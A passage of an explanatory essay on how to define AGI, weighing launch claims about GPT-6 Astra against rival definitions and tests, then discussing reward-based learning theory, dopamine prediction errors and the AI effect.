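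GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but these notes failed partly because its harness showed it only six at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle was coming. GLM saw the right note on only 40 of 154 returns to a familiar rule. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, check and reuse a program for each rule, it saved 74% on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on new ones. So GLM could keep a skill when told how, but this did not make it better at learning new ones.

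Most of these results come from small models on the easiest of the three ARC tests, and the method that worked best needed a stronger model as a teacher. The results don't show what Astra would retain. To test that, someone could have Astra play a long series of unfamiliar games, bring some of them back weeks later with new levels, and compare how many actions it needs with how many are needed by people who had played the same series.

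## One system judged by rival definitions: GPT-6 Astra

Three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

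Huang had been more specific in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). According to R&D World, Huang was thinking of an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away", and he said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post doesn't mention the billion-dollar test.

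Brockman was less definite. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that people have their own definitions of AGI, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check this prediction, because it is about how people will use a word. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that he also described AGI as a mission or almost spiritual concept, and objects that nobody can refute a feeling.

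OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so both men's companies benefit if people believe them. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence.

### Replacing workers

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, by the work machines can do in place of people. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the system must outperform humans at most valuable work and also be able to do it without someone directing every step.

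An economic definition measures something people have reason to care about, but doing valuable work isn't the same as thinking well. A self-service checkout can replace a cashier without understanding anything, and some things that take intelligence, such as comforting a friend, are unpaid. The charter also leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be and how much supervision is allowed. If nursing and bricklaying count, a system with no body is at a serious disadvantage.

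Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Yet machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

Even OpenAI's definition of AGI varies between reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) states it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A machine could meet that definition and still be unable to do some human jobs, such as nursing.

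OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that Astra has improved, but not whether it outperforms office workers, which depends on how they would score on the same tests.

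### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Shane Legg, who devised universal intelligence with Hutter, is one of them. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks it can do. There are five levels of performance above "No AI":

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
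- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

A system can be at any of these levels in one narrow field or across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as a virtuoso at a narrow task and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". For "Competent AGI", a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system that matched that adult on 60 out of 100 tasks would qualify, even if it were hopeless at the other 40. It could still fail to meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten abilities.

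Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate question about how people use a system. A chatbot that acts only when asked could therefore be AGI under their definition, but not under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas also separates generality from performance. He tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because even early LLMs could do an open-ended range of tasks they had not been directly trained for. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better.

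### Ten tasks

Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the *Nature* argument, and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up a list of ten tasks. They count success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Roytburg mentions three of them: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

She presents these as things a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any adult could write such a screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes several of the tasks as looking more like superintelligence than AGI. A system can fail two tasks and still pass the test, but if more than two are beyond almost everyone, an ordinary person would fail it. Astra's failing would then be poor evidence that it is less capable than an ordinary person.

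Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped develop another definition of AGI before he answered Huang with this list. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list before Astra existed, so they didn't make it harder in response to Astra.

### Astra under eleven standards

The table gives a verdict on Astra under each definition or test, based on public evidence from around the time of its launch.

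| Definition or test | What it asks for | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, including some the model was not directly trained to do | Astra can do this, as the LLMs of 2023 could | Met |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | At least an unskilled person's level on a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023, and Astra is much stronger | Met |
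| Chen and colleagues | Almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do | High scores in mathematics, software and science | Met, if their argument about earlier LLMs is right |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | At least the median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | Many benchmark scores, but no broad comparison with skilled adults | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Office and computer tasks, but no comparison with workers across most occupations | Untested |
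| Fridman's question to Huang | The ability to build a $1 billion company | No known company that Astra started and grew | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's versatility across ten abilities | Published totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Untested |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Learned simple games in fewer actions than the human baseline | Untested for most skills |
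| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of the ten tasks | Some evidence on learning games, but no published attempt at the whole list | Untested |
| Turing | Passing for a human in conversation | A pass by GPT-4.5, a different model | Untested |
| Bach | Better learning than a person's, from far less text and without vast computing power | OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips | Not met |

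Some of the entries are open to argument. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a fair substitute for comparing Astra with skilled adults could classify it as Competent AGI. Researchers could check this by having skilled adults in many fields do the same tasks as Astra under the same conditions.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. A large enough set of tests could still settle most of the "untested" verdicts. Astra clearly meets one of Agüera y Arcas's and Bach's definitions and fails the other, but no test of Astra will reconcile the two, because both men could be right about Astra.

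### Evidence from other models

Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced the proof. Astra then translated it into a formal language and checked it. Outside mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result when the AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September.

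The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build. Astra's own contribution is evidence that it can formalize difficult mathematics, but not that it could have found the proof. The AGI Society likewise lists only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain from its design.

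Evidence against Astra can have the same problem of coming from a different model. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He would need to repeat the experiment with Astra to see whether it has the same limitation. Similarly, GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories only shows where Astra might be weak.

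### An earlier claim of AGI

Aguilera Briones asks how useful definitions of AGI are for one purpose, settling public disputes about whether it has arrived. The paper rates each definition high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth across different kinds of task?
3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
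4. Does it specify which people, or what other standard, to compare the system with?
5. Does its threshold keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who may change it, who decides whether a system has met it, who gains from a particular decision, and whether anyone can check or appeal that decision.

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that earlier systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks, though no particular person made the claim in those words. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Those definitions got four "low" ratings and one "partial", while those based on psychological tests and on learning efficiency each got three "high" ratings and two "partial".

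A low rating means a definition is bad at settling disputes, not that it is wrong about intelligence. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters still need to test the framework.

The paper notes that the phrase "a well-educated adult" is ambiguous. A system can outperform such a person on many separate tasks without having the person's full range of abilities, just as a calculator and a chess program together beat almost everyone at arithmetic and chess. People who accept the claim may be thinking of performance on separate tasks, while those who reject it are thinking of the full range of abilities.

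New evidence has weakened one of the verdicts. Aguilera Briones relied partly on the low scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which leading models have since far exceeded. The newer scores don't establish that Astra can learn any human skill efficiently, but the old ones are no longer a reason to think it can't. Better results can change the verdict under a fixed definition, but they don't show whether AGI should be defined by learning efficiency or task performance.

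### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes a way to find out whether a dispute is about words. In one of its examples, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

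Chalmers's test works like this:

1. Ban the word that seems to be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not only about the word. If there isn't, it probably is.

He allows an exception for concepts so basic that nobody can express them in other words. "AGI" is not such a concept, because people can talk about tasks, workers and learning instead.

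Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the early LLMs, while Brockman thinks people will look back and say that it arrived at about the time of Astra. This disagreement disappears when their claims are restated without the word "AGI". Agüera y Arcas is then saying that the early models could do an open-ended range of tasks, and Brockman that Astra can do much more demanding work, which can both be true.

Halperin and the heads of the AI companies still disagree when the word "AGI" is left out, because they predict different rates of economic growth. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk of growth of 5%, 10% or more. Halperin expects the next five years to be like the dot-com boom, but "twice as fast and twice as hard". In a survey he helped run, most groups expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a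 year, an extra half a point would make it 28% larger after ten years, while growth of 10% a year would make it 159% larger.

Halperin thinks we can look for signs of this sooner in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, which both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates.

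He considers share prices a worse guide, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 now at a real rate of 2%, but about $39 at 10%. So AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall even if Nvidia's profits rose.

Interest rates are also an ambiguous test. Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to AI companies' spending on equipment. Roytburg says Astra added little. Halperin also cites a paper in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. He takes this as a sign that the models disappointed investors, but he also says fear of AI could push yields down by making investors move money into government bonds. Even an unambiguous measure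 would show only what investors expect, so the growth figures will be better evidence when they come.

### A contract that depended on AGI

A dispute about a word can still have serious consequences if people have agreed to act on the answer. For several years, part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

According to Aguilera Briones, the terms in force from 2019 initially left that decision to OpenAI, which had a financial interest in the answer. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI arrived. OpenAI would still declare when that had happened, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. If Brockman's remark had been a formal declaration, the panel would have had to decide whether Astra was AGI. Its choice between two definitions in the table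 could have determined whether Microsoft kept its exclusive rights.

The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms.

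The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concludes that the AGI clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel is gone too, though Aguilera Briones says the public documents don't settle whether it is. So Brockman's words in September had no known effect on Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments.

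The label may still influence investors and governments, but its effect on share prices is hard to isolate. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while the data-centre company CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that investors were responding to OpenAI having the best model again, which they could believe without thinking that Astra was AGI.

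Microsoft and OpenAI avoided further arguments about the meaning of "AGI" by using dates instead. That works for a licence, which can expire on a set date. A law that takes effect when machines reach a certain level of ability can't rely on a date, because nobody knows when that will happen. Legislators would have to specify which tasks a machine must be able to do, how well and with how much help, and who will check.

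## Whether a science of learning could tell us what intelligence is

Replacing "AGI" with a date or a list of tasks doesn't explain what intelligence is. Scientists have sometimes discovered what something is without agreeing on a definition beforehand, as chemists did with water. Perhaps researchers who study learning could do the same for intelligence. The best argument that they could goes like this:

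1. Learning produces intelligent behaviour.
2. Researchers are coming to understand how learning works.
3. So they will come to understand what produces intelligent behaviour.
4. Anyone who understands what produces intelligent behaviour knows what intelligence is.
5. So a science of learning will tell us what intelligence is.

If the argument works, ordinary research will eventually settle how to define intelligence. The argument fails if intelligent behaviour depends too much on something other than learning, if researchers understand less about learning than they think, or if knowing what causes a thing is different from knowing what it is.

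### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind argue that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximize reward, and that learning to maximize reward could produce every kind of intelligence. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, planning and social skill. Silver and colleagues think even a silly reward could produce a wide range of abilities. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might benefit from learning about tides, persuading people to help, inventing better tools and founding a pebble-collecting company.

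The paper's hypothesis is that an agent's abilities serve its reward, however it came to have them. Its conjecture is that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich environment will acquire those abilities in practice. Only the conjecture supports the idea that learning produces intelligence. The hypothesis could be true of an animal that learned nothing, because evolution could have built in every ability it needed. Silver and colleagues mention the newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

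The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its only reward was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of each game. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero became strong at all of them just by maximizing wins, and the same method produced different skills in chess. So a simple reward can produce many abilities, at least in a board game. But AlphaZero could keep learning through millions of games however often it lost, and an animal can't learn that way from mistakes that kill it, such as a squirrel misjudging a hawk.

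TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and comes without specific evidence. The second objection overlooks the evidence from AlphaZero, but the first is harder to answer. Whatever an agent does, someone can invent a reward that it maximizes, and even a stone maximizes a reward for lying still. Economists have a similar problem when they assume that self-interest lies behind every act. *Reward is not enough* (2022) points out that Amartya Sen criticized this assumption at length.

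Silver and colleagues know that anyone can tailor a reward to a behaviour. They say their claim is much stronger, because they expect abilities to arise from rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. That claim has content but is hard to refute. If an agent collected pebbles for ten years and never learned to ask for help, they could say that the agent was too weak or its environment too simple. To make the conjecture testable, they would have to specify the agent, the environment and the time allowed before the experiment.

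Choosing a reward is also harder than the pebble example suggests. *Reward Is Not Enough*, an online essay, uses the example of designing a songbird's brain. The bird has to divide its time between practising its song and foraging. The obvious choice is to reward it for singing well, since its brain already contains a mechanism that judges how good a song sounds, but this reward may lead it to practise when it should be looking for food.

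Silver and colleagues could answer that the real reward is survival or reproduction, which singing and eating both serve. But a young bird finds out whether its song attracts a mate only long after it practised a particular note. Its built-in ability to judge its own song solves this problem by providing immediate feedback, but that ability comes from evolution. Silver and colleagues allow for internal rewards of this kind. If they are right to do so, a good part of the explanation of birdsong lies in what evolution supplied before the bird learned anything.

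*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be specified with a Markov reward, which takes no account of what happened earlier. For example, suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red lever and a blue one. It has to pull the same colour in both rooms, and either colour is acceptable. Call the rewards for red and blue *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The two correct policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, while the two incorrect ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs have the same total, so the correct policies can't both earn more than the incorrect ones.

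A reward that also depended on the agent's previous pull would solve the problem, and Silver and colleagues' framework permits one. They also distinguish their hypothesis from the claim that a reward can represent every goal. The theorem therefore doesn't refute their hypothesis, but it shows that whoever chooses the reward may first need to understand the task quite well.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

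The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain language by reward in his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*. As a behaviourist, he explained what animals and people do by their history of stimuli and reinforcement instead of by what goes on in their minds. A rat presses a lever more often if pressing has brought it food, and Skinner thought that people learn to speak in much the same way.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* in a 1959 review. He accepted that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the lights and the food, but argued that they lose those meanings when applied to ordinary speech. Someone looking at a painting might say that it is Dutch, that it clashes with the wallpaper or that it hangs too low. Skinner could say that a different property of the painting prompted each remark, but he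 could identify the property only after hearing the remark. He could also say that people who talk to themselves find it rewarding, but his only evidence of the reward was that they talk.

Chomsky also argued that children master a complicated grammar quickly, without careful training from their parents, and soon understand sentences they have never heard before. He concluded that people must be specially equipped to learn language, and that nobody could explain how they learn it without studying what the learner contributes.

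Silver and colleagues trace their view of language back to Skinner, but say that their agents, unlike his, can build up and use an internal state. This answers the complaint that behaviourists ignored what happens inside the learner, but not Chomsky's point about the painting. That objection doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because its programmers fixed the reward before training began. It is harder to avoid with a squirrel, since biologists have to work out what a squirrel finds rewarding partly from what it does.

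Learning produces much intelligent behaviour, but in animals it depends on abilities and rewards that evolution supplied. One could defend the first step of the argument by counting evolution as a kind of learning. But understanding learning would then include understanding everything that evolution built into each brain, which makes the second step much harder to defend. One could instead deny that the gazelle's escape is intelligent, because the gazelle never learned it. Chollet could agree, but someone who defines intelligence as success at reaching goals could not. The first step would then assume a definition of intelligence, which the argument was supposed to discover.

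### How animals learn to expect a reward

The second step looks much stronger, at least for simple kinds of learning. Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal responds to a neutral cue, such as a sound, once the cue has regularly come before food. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s showed that animals don't always link two events that happen close together, contrary to what psychologists had first assumed. In a typical version, a rat first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, followed by the same food. In what psychologists call blocking, the rat learns nothing about the sound, although the sound always comes just before the food.

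Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a rule that changes the strength, *w*, of each cue present:

Δw = α × (r − v)

Here r is the reward that arrives, v is the reward that all the cues together predict, and α is the speed of learning. The difference r − v is the prediction error. If the food counts as 1 and α is 0.5, the light predicts nothing on the first trial, so the error is 1 and the light's strength rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the strength rises to 0.75. After many trials the strength is close to 1. When the experimenter then adds the sound, the light already predicts the food, so the error is close to zero and the sound gains almost no strength.

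If the experimenter doubles the food when adding the sound, the error is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rat should learn about the sound after all. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that experimenters have found this effect. Braun (2021) lists other results that the rule explains, including extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a cue after the food stops coming. But the rule does not explain why an animal that has often met a cue without reward is slower to learn about it later. It also treats each trial as a single event, so it can't explain how an animal knows when to expect the food.

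In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to work from moment to moment. Their method, temporal-difference learning, estimates V(t), the total reward still to come at time t, with later rewards counting for less. The error is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The learner then adds α × δ(t) to V(t). It doesn't have to wait for the reward to correct its estimate, just as a commuter who meets a traffic jam can revise her arrival time before she gets home.

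Suppose a light comes on at step 1 and juice worth 1 arrives at step 2, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero. On the first trial, the juice causes an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so V(2) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, there is an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 at the light, so V(1) rises to 0.225 and the light has begun to predict the juice. Eventually V(2) reaches 1, V(1) reaches 0.9, and the juice causes no error. The light's arrival still causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, because the learner can't tell when the light will come on.

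*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares errors like these with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. The table shows the recordings alongside the worked example.

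| Event | Error in the example | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | Burst of activity |
| Light, after training | 0.81 | Burst of activity |
| Expected juice arrives | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | −1 | Drop below the usual rate |

The drop came exactly when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light. If the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved in these ways.

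Such a close match still doesn't prove that dopamine makes animals learn. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment that tested this with blocking. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats, which then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. In effect, the activation created a prediction error where, according to the rule, there should have been none.

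Later findings have complicated the theory. Dopamine neurons do different jobs, and many do not signal reward errors. Some respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, which should cause no error if only value counts. Dopamine release can also rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though a small change to the theory can explain this. The hardest finding to reconcile with the theory is that dopamine helps animals learn links between events when no reward is involved. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory greatly or to abandon it. One proposal is that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions about reward.

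Schultz and colleagues had already seen that a single number showing that things are better than expected does not identify what was good, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a similar criticism of Silver and colleagues, who prefer a single reward and treat rewards with several parts as special cases.

### What the success revealed about intelligence

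Temporal-difference learning is one of the most successful theories in psychology, and nobody needed a definition of intelligence to develop it. The monkeys' neurons would have behaved in the same way whether Minsky or Schank had the better definition. The theory also doesn't separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. Versions of it account for how bees choose flowers and have trained programs to play backgammon. Schultz and colleagues also built a simulated creature with only three adjustable weights, which learned that blue blocks held more reward than green ones, and green more than red. The recordings from monkeys can't settle whether this creature has a tiny amount of intelligence or none.

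But research did change how psychologists defined learning. Many had defined it as a gradual change in observable behaviour. Edward Tolman then showed that rats that had explored a maze without reward could use what they had learned once the maze contained food. Psychologists could have kept the old definition and said that the rats learned nothing while exploring, but they would then have needed another word for what the rats gained, and that word would have been more useful for explaining what the rats did next.

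A science of learning can give people reasons to change a definition. In Tolman's case, the reason was that the old definition left out something that affected later behaviour. The work on dopamine has not yet given people a similar reason to change a definition of intelligence.

### Learning by predicting the next word

Silver and colleagues published their paper the year before ChatGPT appeared. They accepted that training a system to predict text had brought progress on many language problems at once. But they argued that prediction alone can't be enough for an agent with goals, because it doesn't determine which action the agent should choose. They also thought that a system trained on a fixed collection of data would mainly solve problems whose solutions were already largely in the data.

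Next-word training relies on prediction errors too. Suppose a model assigns "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "floor" 0.3 after "The cat sat on the". If the next word is "mat", the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "mat" and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for "floor". Training uses these errors to make "mat" more likely in that position and "floor" less likely, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule uses prediction errors to adjust an animal's expectation of food.

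The success of LLMs confirms Silver and colleagues' claim that one general objective can produce many abilities that researchers used to study separately, such as translation, summarizing and answering questions. But much of this came from predicting text, not from seeking rewards in a rich environment, which counts against their view. One could call each correct prediction a reward, but that reward would be chosen to produce the behaviour, and Silver and colleagues said they meant something stronger.

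Today's LLMs can't show whether prediction is enough on its own, because companies usually then train them with rewards. When an LLM helps to solve an open problem in mathematics, either kind of training could be the reason. Researchers could test this by giving the same new problems to a model before and after its reward training. If only the later version solved them, Silver and colleagues would have a good reply to anyone who thinks prediction is enough.

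LLMs also weaken part of Chomsky's argument about children. Engineers do not build a grammar into an LLM, yet it learns to write grammatical sentences. This is strong evidence against the idea that no general learning method could master grammar from examples. But children hear only a tiny fraction of the words that an LLM reads, so Chomsky could still be right about how they learn.

LLMs also show that the second step of the argument is ambiguous about what it means to understand learning. Engineers know the rule for next-word training exactly, but they can't work out from it alone which problems a trained network will be able to solve. If understanding learning means knowing the rule, we already understand how LLMs learn from text. But the argument depends on knowing what the rule produces in a particular system, and we are still far from knowing that.

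### Temperature, memory and life

A complete explanation of how something comes about may still leave its definition open. Economists could discover exactly how people become rich without settling whether "rich" refers to income or wealth. Yet scientific explanations have sometimes changed what people mean by a word, and in different ways.

People once judged temperature mainly by touch. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one beside it, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists later found that the temperature of a simple gas, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to the average energy of its moving molecules. This connected thermometer readings with pressure and the flow of heat. Physicists also assign a temperature to the radiation inside a furnace, so the mechanism need not be the same everywhere. Their general definition of temperature is based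 on how a system's entropy, roughly the number of ways its parts can be arranged, changes with its energy.

Intelligence would be like temperature if researchers could measure one quantity in people, crows and LLMs that predicted how well each would do at unfamiliar tasks. It would also have to explain why existing tests sometimes mislead us, as physics explains why a metal railing feels colder than the air around it. The mechanism that produces the quantity could differ between a brain and a computer. The g factor does some of this for people, but nobody has shown that it measures the same thing in machines, and nobody has been able to calculate Chollet's learning efficiency for an LLM.

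In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days, even though he didn't remember having done it before.

In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues gave people a game in which they had to learn to forecast the weather from sets of cards. People with amnesia got better at forecasting but remembered little about the sessions. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, remembered the sessions but had trouble learning to forecast. Each group kept the ability that the other had lost, which is good evidence that the brain has more than one memory system. For someone with amnesia, such as Henry Molaison, the question "Does he have a good memory?"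 therefore no longer has a single answer.

Intelligence would be like memory if researchers could damage one part of it and spare another, then do the reverse, and if separate scores for, say, reasoning and learning predicted behaviour better than any overall score. Machines show some signs of this. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. In Lenton and colleagues' experiments, one system kept the skills it had learned without getting measurably better at learning new ones.

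Many biologists and philosophers once believed that living things contained a vital force that ordinary matter lacked. As chemistry came to explain digestion, growth and heredity, biologists no longer needed to assume such a force, but they still have no agreed definition of life. NASA's working definition is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Viruses evolve but can't sustain themselves without a host, and mules are almost always sterile, so biologists can agree about how both work and still disagree about whether they meet the definition. Researchers can develop vaccines without resolving that disagreement.

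Intelligence would be like life if researchers explained planning, language, learning and other abilities one at a time, and found no quantity or small set of systems that tied them together. People would still use the word for a loose collection of abilities, but scientists could predict behaviour just as well without it. Evidence that octopuses, crows and people solve similar problems by unrelated processes would give some support to this outcome, though a common measure could still exist.

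Intelligence currently looks most like memory, at least in machines. People who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, while a machine can be excellent at one and hopeless at another. Better measurements could change that picture, and the answer may differ between people and machines. No one could have known the outcome in any of these cases from the everyday meaning of the word.

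### When a solved task stops counting

People have often stopped treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has acquired it, a pattern called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it, and a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess, speech recognition and reading printed text once seemed to be signs of intelligence, but many people now consider them ordinary computing.

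Defenders of AI often complain that sceptics move the goalposts. Sometimes sceptics do, but sometimes they have learned that a test was a poor sign of what they cared about. Many people expected a machine to need broad powers of judgement and planning to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without them, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of broad ability in machines.

Winning at chess is much weaker evidence that a machine has broad ability once we know that narrow machines can play chess well. Suppose that before we see a machine play, the odds that it can handle a wide range of new tasks are 1 to 10. If broadly able machines are 100 times as likely as narrow ones to play champion chess, a win raises the odds to 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%. If they are only twice as likely, a win raises the odds to 2 to 10, or about 17%.

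We can tell the two kinds of change apart by asking what people expected a success to show. If they expected a champion chess machine to be good at many other things, and it isn't, they have learned something about the test. If it is good at those things, and they still demand a harder test before calling it intelligent, they are moving the goalposts. They are also moving the goalposts if they set a standard that most people would fail but go on calling people intelligent.

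Something similar happened with animals in 1960, when Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees strip leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Many scientists at the time thought that only humans made tools. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would have to redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human. Scientists mostly decided that toolmaking had been a poor way to define humans. That was reasonable, because chimpanzees did make tools but still differed from people in many other ways.

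The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that once people understand how a system works, they tend to call it just computation, a tendency known as the AI effect. If an ability stopped counting as intelligence once someone explained it, a science of learning could never tell us what intelligence is. Someone who says that an LLM is "just predicting the next word" therefore needs to name something the model can't do, or a process that intelligence requires and the model lacks.

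## Whether machines are human-like

A schoolchild works out 52 − 17 and gets 45 because she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 2 and 5 − 1), a common mistake among children learning to subtract. Her teacher and a calculator both get 35, but that doesn't make the calculator much like the teacher. A program that got 45, and made the same mistake whenever a subtraction required borrowing, would be strikingly like the child.

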